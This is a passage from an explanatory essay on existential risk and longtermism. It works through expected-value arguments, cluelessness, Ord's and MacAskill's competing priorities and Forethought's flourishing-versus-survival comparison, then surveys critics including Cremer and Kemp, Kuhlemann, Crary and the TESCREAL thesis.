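| 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years |

If civilisation spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, its value grows roughly with the cube of time. Dividing *r* by ten then multiplies the total value by about ten thousand instead of ten.

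Nobody knows what *r* is, and this uncertainty has a surprising effect. Suppose you are 99% confident that it is 0.1% a year, and give a 1% probability to its being one in ten million. The expected duration is:

0.99 × 1,000 years + 0.01 × 10,000,000 years = 100,990 years

Averaging the two values of *r* first would have given about 1,010 years. The correct answer is a hundred times longer, and nearly all of it comes from a possibility you consider very unlikely. So doubts about whether effects persist weaken longtermism less than one might expect, provided that people maximise expected value. Tarsney therefore concludes that the longtermist usually wins on expected value, but on some reasonable views about the world, only because of small probabilities of enormous gains. Someone who would refuse to give Pascal's mugger their wallet can reasonably hesitate to accept this argument too.

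### Cluelessness

Effects can also last without anyone knowing whether they are good. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In its simple form, it makes little difference to what we should do. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road could eventually lead to a tyranny, but it could just as easily prevent one. These possibilities cancel out, so they give no reason against helping.

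It is harder when there are real reasons on both sides. Beckstead gives a good example, although he uses it to make a different point. Suppose that the big nuclear powers have a 1% chance of fighting each other in the next century, that such a war has a 1% chance of turning into a large nuclear exchange, and that an exchange on that scale has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If people got through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of war might fall by a hundredth. One year of faster progress would then be worth:

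0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 10 billion years = 100 years

The indirect effect is a hundred times as large as the year gained. But Beckstead acknowledges that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead, for example because progress also creates new weapons. He doubts that the two effects would exactly cancel. If they don't, the effect on existential risk is probably the most important thing about speeding up progress, and we don't know whether it is good or bad.

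This is at least as much of a problem for ordinary charity as for longtermism. Bednets also affect population, economic growth and politics for centuries, and counting only the lives saved leaves those effects out. Greaves explains in an interview, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that she does not consider cluelessness an objection to longtermism. Cluelessness can even be a reason to prefer work on extinction, where the most important effect is the intended one. Someone who vaccinates against a deadly virus has a better idea of how this changes the long-run future than someone who builds a school.

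That advantage is only a matter of degree, though. Research meant to make AI safe might also make it more capable, or reassure companies enough that they move faster. Even on their smallest estimate of the future, Greaves and MacAskill put the gain from AI safety work at 100 lives for each $100 spent. If the work could also raise the risk by half as much as they think it would reduce it, the result could be anywhere from 50 lives lost to 100 gained. Assuming a larger future population increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, so whether a project is worth funding still depends on judgement about the people and the research.

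Greaves and MacAskill answer that society could act indirectly, by paying for research into which projects work or by putting money into a fund for future generations to spend when they know more. The future would be beyond our influence only if every present option were useless and there were almost no chance of ever finding a better one. This is a good reply where more research could resolve the uncertainty, but it helps less with effects that no amount of study will make predictable. A fund would also have to survive long enough, under governments that respect its purpose, to do any good.

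### Ord and MacAskill on what to do first

The two best-known popular books on the subject recommend different strategies. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It could then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, on a "long reflection" about which future would be best before committing itself to anything irreversible. Ord doesn't need to know what an ideal future looks like, because his strategy leaves the choice to people who will have had much longer to think about it.

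MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives more weight to changing values as well as ensuring survival. He judges a long-term change by its significance (how much better it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depends on someone acting now). Imagine a reform that makes each century 1% better and lasts for 1,000 centuries, with only a 10% chance that it would never have happened otherwise. Multiplying the three gives:

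0.01 × 1,000 centuries × 0.1 = 1 century

Edison's light bulb would score poorly on contingency, while the US Constitution would score much better. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was less inevitable than people now assume, which suggests moral beliefs can depend on what particular people do. Preventing extinction scores well on all three measures, so it remains a priority in his book. He also wants to strengthen liberal institutions so moral progress can continue and no single set of values becomes permanent too early.

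Ord shares that worry, since his long reflection would be impossible if someone had already fixed humanity's values. The books differ on how far we can count on safety coming before values are fixed. If humanity becomes safe while it can still change its mind, later generations can correct most of our mistakes, so it makes sense to concentrate on reaching safety. But one of the few things that might reduce existential risk quickly is an AI, or a government with an AI, powerful enough to control every danger. The rise of such a power could end the danger and decide whose values prevail at the same time. That would leave no safe period for the reflection, and people would have to work on safety and values together.

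### Is surviving enough?

MacAskill has since taken this idea much further at Forethought. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark of priority" as making survival more likely. He calls these two aims Flourishing and Surviving. Surviving means avoiding anything that would soon lock humanity into a future worth almost nothing, such as extinction or a takeover by machines whose own existence has no value.

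Most people picture utopia as a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of whatever we now enjoy. According to *Introducing Better Futures*, the step from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future people could feasibly achieve. A single mistake might be enough to lose most of the value. For example, suppose that a civilisation has to get ten separate things right, such as how it treats digital minds and how it shares out the resources of space. If it does 80% as well as possible on each, and the value of the whole is the product of the ten scores, it achieves:

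0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

It would therefore lose almost nine-tenths of what was possible, despite doing fairly well at everything. If the scores added up instead, it would achieve 80%. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and much of the dispute depends on it.

To compare the two aims, call a near-worthless future 0 and the best feasible future 1. The expected value of the future is then the probability of surviving multiplied by the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites Ord's estimate of 16% for the total existential risk this century, which leaves an 84% chance of surviving. It also cites much lower estimates for extinction alone, of 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters. Using Ord's figure, and supposing that surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average, the results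 are:

| Change | Chance of surviving | Average value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| All the risk disappears | 100% | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Surviving futures become twice as good | 84% | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| Survival becomes one percentage point more likely | 85% | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Surviving futures improve by 0.01 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.092 |

Removing all the risk gains 0.016, while doubling the value of surviving futures gains more than five times as much. On these figures, survival is already close to its maximum, so it has less room to improve than flourishing does. Lower estimates of risk would leave it even less room. But if surviving futures were worth 0.9 on average, removing the risk would gain 0.144, and making those futures perfect would gain only 0.084.

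Someone following maxipok would choose an extra percentage point in the chance of survival over any improvement in the quality of the future, however large. According to Forethought, the rule depends on a "dichotomous" view, on which most possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best. If that were true, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be almost the same as the expected value of the future, and maximising one would maximise the other. But if many futures are worth 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 on a scale where the best is worth 1, maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe may not maximise expected value.

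### Four replies

Defenders of maxipok can point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already includes badly flawed futures, so maxipok covers the worst cases. But wherever the threshold for catastrophe is set, maxipok gives no weight to improvements that don't affect whether the future crosses it, such as Beckstead's example of a future made one thousandth better.

They might also expect a surviving civilisation to correct its own mistakes. People who have millions of years to think may come to agree on what is good, as Ord hopes they will during the long reflection, and then nearly every future in which civilisation survives would be close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reply in *Against Maxipok* that values, institutions and the distribution of power may become fixed this century. Advanced AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely, and whoever settles space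 first could keep the advantage. Their case therefore depends heavily on forecasts about AI. If nothing becomes fixed for thousands of years, attempts to improve the distant future by changing today's values will probably have no lasting effect.

People also agree much more widely that extinction would be bad than on what would make a future excellent. A campaign to improve humanity's values might spread the campaigners' own, and if those were wrong, success would make the future worse. Some efforts to improve the future still make sense, since preventing any one group from taking control helps people with many different values. But this risk favours modest aims like that over any detailed plan for the best possible world.

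MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his view. He thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to do anything about. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, a participant suggested that more people will want to prevent extinction than to change the values of the distant future, so work on extinction will have more allies and work on values will stay more neglected. MacAskill agreed, and pointed out that Americans alone would be willing to pay an enormous amount to avoid extinction, judging by what the US government assumes they will pay for their own safety. A longtermist could conclude that other people will eventually pay for survival, and that long-term donations would do more good elsewhere. But governments currently spend far less on preventing catastrophes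 than those figures would justify.

In the table, 0.01 of extra quality is worth 8.4 times as much as an extra percentage point in the chance of survival, so flourishing is the better investment only if it costs less than 8.4 times as much. Researchers have at least rough estimates of what it costs to find an asteroid or prepare for a pandemic, but nobody has a comparable figure for raising the quality of a surviving civilisation by 0.01.

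## What do critics say the concept leaves out?

Thorstad criticises longtermism using its own methods. Other critics, including several who work on existential risk, think those methods are part of the problem. Some say studying one danger at a time hides how disasters combine. Others object that a small group of similar people decides which futures count as good, or that the size of the future makes present suffering look unimportant.

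### When several things fail at once

Disaster researchers call the event that starts a disaster, such as an eruption, a hazard. The harm also depends on vulnerability (the weaknesses that make a society less able to cope) and exposure (the people and systems the hazard can reach).

Suppose that a volcano dims the sun and cuts the world's grain harvest by 10% for a year, which is 1.2 months' worth of food. In one world, governments hold two months of grain in reserve. In another they hold half a month's worth, and exporting countries respond to rising prices by refusing to sell abroad. The whole shortage then falls on importing countries, which have a fifth of the world's people:

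| | Large reserves | Small reserves and export bans |
|---|---|---|
| Food lost | 1.2 months' worth | 1.2 months' worth |
| Food in reserve | 2 months' worth | 0.5 months' worth |
| World shortage | None | 0.7 months' worth, or about 6% of a year's food |
| Shortage in importing countries | None | About 29% of a year's food |

The eruption is the same in both worlds. The small reserves are a vulnerability, and the importing countries are exposed because they depend on harvests elsewhere. The export bans are a response that makes things worse. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) want researchers to follow climate science and treat harmful responses as another component of risk.

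They also describe a case in which one danger sets off another. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This does not seem to threaten a global catastrophe by itself, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

Beard and Torres trace this way of thinking within the field to a 2014 paper by Seth Baum, a risk researcher, and Itsuki Handoh, who models the Earth's systems. Baum and Handoh began with planetary boundaries, a framework for judging how far people can safely disturb the environment. They asked how likely humanity is to cross a threshold beyond which it could no longer adapt. The threshold is a range over which an irreversible loss goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. Beard and Torres think the framework is important but admit it is still underdeveloped.

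In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed describing any catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. An asteroid, a supervolcano and cities burning in a nuclear war would all do much of their damage by filling the air with material that blocks sunlight. Bostrom and Ćirković's book had put asteroids and supervolcanoes under nature and nuclear war under hostile acts.

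This affects what is worth funding. A grain reserve would help after any of the three, so someone who compares it with asteroid detection only as a defence against asteroids will miss much of its value.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study disaster law and policy, went further in a 2018 paper on "boring apocalypses". They point out that small shocks have destabilised vulnerable civilisations before, and infer that an existential catastrophe might start without an enormous hazard. They say preventing nuclear war would be a "hollow" achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later.

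A list of causes is still useful for prevention. An astronomer has to look for asteroids, and a laboratory inspector needs to know which pathogens are dangerous. Beard and Torres acknowledge that the older approach gave researchers a clear programme of tracing the routes to disaster and blocking them. Cremer and Kemp don't want anyone to stop studying hazards. People at the centre of the older approach have also adopted some of the same ideas. Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg and a colleague, for example, distinguish between preventing a disaster, stopping it from becoming global, and making sure some people survive if it does.

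It is much less clear how much existential risk comes from combinations of smaller failures. The collapse of past civilisations shows that a modest shock can bring down a fragile society, but not that it could end every society for good. Even if the famine in the example were among the worst in history, humanity would recover unless something else also went wrong.

### Disasters that build up slowly

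Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, thinks the field has concentrated on "sexy" risks. These start suddenly, fit neatly into a discipline, and come from technology, which suits our belief in human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks such as soil erosion, overfishing and shortages of fresh water build up over decades, and no single discipline covers them. They result from ordinary behaviour like having children and earning a living. People also get used to each small loss, so they may not notice how much they have lost overall.

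In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine and a series of smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock brings it down.

The usual definitions allow for a slow catastrophe, and even Ord's covers a gradual process that passes a point of no return. But it is hard to show that overfishing or soil erosion has such a point, and that passing it would ruin humanity's whole future. Kuhlemann's list also includes overpopulation, an issue she campaigns on, although the demographic models that Thorstad prefers project a population decline.

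Kuhlemann can reply that the distinction matters less than longtermists think. In her view, extinction would be bad because of what it would do to the people living through it, not because of the future it would prevent. If so, a slow disaster that killed half of humanity would belong in much the same category as one that killed everyone.

### Who decides which futures are good?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. The approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which says that people ought to produce as much wellbeing as possible. Cremer and Kemp treat it as an ideal type, like "capitalism", so a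 writer can share the general outlook without accepting every part of it.

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe seems more neutral because it leaves humanity's potential unspecified, but Cremer and Kemp think this only hides its reliance on a view of what makes a society good. Ord's long reflection comes only after humanity is safe from threats that include a permanent dystopia, and people can't identify a dystopia without such a view. Cremer and Kemp accept that this is not much of a problem for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid.

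They give several kinds of evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are an even smaller group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The second survey is weak evidence about existential risk researchers, because many of them aren't transhumanists. Jehn and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found imbalances among the field's own authors.

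Cremer and Kemp think this matters because the researchers seek political influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risks, and a think tank has passed the field's advice to the British government. The field also depends on a few very rich donors, some of whom have advisory roles at the institutes they support.

One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is dangerous technology. They ask why researchers so rarely propose stopping new inventions if most of the risk comes from them. Bostrom and others have argued that a permanent ban on a useful technology is unlikely to hold. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp point to weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. The complaint is now somewhat dated, because in 2023 the Future of Life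 Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

They propose separating the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and the question of what a good society would be. They also say researchers should state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different backgrounds, and submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

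Part of their case for this is that a varied group can be more accurate than a uniform one, even if its members are individually worse at judging. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 10%. Three similar experts estimate 15%, 16% and 17%, while three people from very different fields estimate 1%, 2% and 27%. Everyone in the second group is further from the truth than any of the experts, but the second group's average is 10%, while the experts' average is 16%. Variety wouldn't help if the second group's errors were all in the same direction, because they wouldn't cancel out.

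### How people in the field responded

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published draft was version 28. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders, though she didn't know whether this fear was justified. She wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical work.

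MacAskill replied that he was sorry about what had happened and would be glad to help fund serious criticism of longtermism. A commenter who made funding decisions promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. Another said that whoever had warned the authors about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

These promises have some value, and Thorstad's work at the Global Priorities Institute suggests that critics could find support. But a funder's promise can't do much about self-censorship. If a young researcher decides not to write a critical paper, there is no rejected application to show it. Greater tolerance among funders also doesn't increase their number.

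Several other commenters thought the paper covered too much and often cited a source instead of making its case. One complained that it hardly considered why people might prefer to slow some technologies and speed up others instead of banning them. The same reader objected to a passage doubting that a permanent future without industry would be "abhorrent" to people who value virtue, freedom or equality. The reader said that nearly half of all children died before industrialisation, and that a future like that would be abhorrent. The paper's point was that the answer depends on one's values, but most parents would easily reject such a future.

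Commenters also asked how a democratic process could include future generations, who can't vote. An assembly may favour its own members. But the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite suggests that it need not be less worried about extinction if those members think about the long-term consequences.

### Does a vast future make present suffering look small?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that wars and epidemics are tragic for the people they affect, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst have been "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He reasoned that they hadn't significantly changed the total amount of human happiness and suffering or the long-term fate of the species. In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and observed that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it.

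Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who wrote *Endgame Philosophy*, find this callous, though they say Bostrom isn't denying past suffering. They object especially to his classing genocide as a local disaster. People who commit genocide want to permanently remove a way of being human from the Earth, so Schuster and Woods think genocide meets Bostrom's own standard for an existential risk.

That doesn't follow from his definition, which requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. But they are right that the classification has encouraged researchers to overlook relevant evidence. When they searched Scopus in March 2020, they found 7,166 papers on genocide and only 100 on human extinction. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the loss of their cultures. Anyone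 studying how people survive such catastrophes could learn a lot from Indigenous peoples.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a similar complaint about climate change in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming could kill everyone. She says that if it would "only" kill billions, their reasoning makes it less urgent than AI or engineered viruses. Yet people are already dying because of climate change, and the worst harm falls on groups that have long suffered injustice.

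She also sees a racist strain in longtermism, and cites Beckstead's claim that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country. He based this claim on innovation rather than race, and in practice it costs much less to save a life in a poor country. But his argument makes the importance of saving someone depend on how productive their country is, which favours people who are already well off.

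Longtermists can answer that protecting the future often protects people now. An engineered pandemic would kill the poor as well as the rich, and the package of measures Shulman and Thornley propose is worth its cost for Americans alive today. This reply is good for pandemics and nuclear war, but much weaker for refuges, which would save few people now living, or for donors who move money from malaria nets to research on the values of a distant civilisation.

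More fundamentally, Crary objects to adding up wellbeing from an impartial point of view at all. She thinks this calculation can't capture the history of injustice, and that effective altruists will therefore tend to favour vaccines over movements that challenge the causes of poverty. Peter Singer also doubts that existential risk should come first, and would return to helping people escape poverty and get an education. Crary thinks that doesn't go far enough, because Singer would still add up wellbeing impartially.

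She is right that the effect of a vaccine is easier to measure than that of a campaign for land rights. But some puzzles of population ethics remain even after we give up the calculations, though she says they disappear. In Parfit's example, Clare still has to decide whether to wait two months before having a child, even if she has never tried to add up anyone's happiness.

### Could the stakes excuse extreme measures?

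Crary infers that longtermist reasoning would justify "almost any means" of avoiding extinction, even if millions of people died, though she acknowledges that some longtermists actively oppose such measures. Torres and Singer have raised the same worry.

Apart from the passage on pre-emptive force in his 2002 paper, Bostrom's article on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) comes closest. He imagines a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction, and says that dealing with it would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for signs of danger. He is describing what people would need if such a technology existed, but he also says that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention, when nobody could be sure it was necessary.

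Cremer and Kemp illustrate this worry with governments that used emergencies to gain power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and fear of a sudden nuclear war left the president able to order a launch alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disasters' severity.

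Defenders reply that there are moral limits on what people may do to bring about a good outcome. Philosophers call these limits side-constraints, and common examples are rules against killing innocent people or breaking promises. When Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to act on strong longtermism, they restrict the argument to choices where doing so would violate no serious side-constraint. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against acting alone or without integrity, however important the cause.

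This answers the charge that longtermists are committed to murder. But many people think such constraints give way when enough is at stake. They wouldn't kill one innocent person to save five, though they might to save a million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, raising the chance of survival by one billionth saves ten million lives in expectation, which is already past that point. So longtermists need constraints that don't weaken as the future gets larger. They also have a practical reason for restraint, because anyone who thinks a terrible act will save the world is very probably wrong.

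### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group longtermism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the hope for a sudden leap in machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and merging with technology), Rationalism (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideals from twentieth-century eugenics and help to explain why companies are racing to build AI that can do almost anything.

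The movement does have personal connections to transhumanism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky was a singularitarian before he helped found LessWrong. Critics link transhumanism to eugenics partly because both aim to improve human beings. Most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves, which is very different from forced sterilisation. Cremer and Kemp still fear that voluntary enhancement could produce a biological caste system if only the rich could afford it.

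The thesis is weaker as an account of what people in these movements believe. The average effective altruist in the 2024 survey was neutral about longtermism, and Yudkowsky now wants to halt the AI race. A shared origin also doesn't show that an argument is wrong, since someone who has never heard of Extropianism can still work out that an engineered virus might kill everyone.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres arrange the history of the field into three waves:

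| Wave | Main influences | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Tracing single causes, the doomsday argument |
| Second, after 2009 | Effective altruism and longtermism | Expected value, expert surveys, comparing causes by neglectedness |
| Third, more recent | Disaster studies, environmental science and public policy | Studying systems and vulnerabilities, drawing on several ethical views |

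They warn that the waves overlap and that many researchers have belonged to more than one. They say they see themselves as part of the third. Torres has changed sides more than most researchers. An earlier definition by Torres, which *Endgame Philosophy* quotes, described existential risk as losing the chance to use much of "our cosmic endowment" to create astronomical amounts of value.

The scheme is a fair guide to when new people and methods arrived, but some of its examples fit badly. *The Limits to Growth*, which the chapter places in the field's prehistory, used computer models of population, pollution and resources in 1972, thirty years before the first wave. The section on the third wave includes the work of Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, although all three were leading figures at the Future of Humanity Institute.

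Numbering the waves also makes the third look like the latest stage of progress, even though Beard and Torres thought that perhaps a significant majority of researchers were still longtermists. Their history stops in 2020. Since then, the field's largest funder has put most of its money for catastrophic risks into AI. This focus on a single hazard is closer to the first two waves than to the third.
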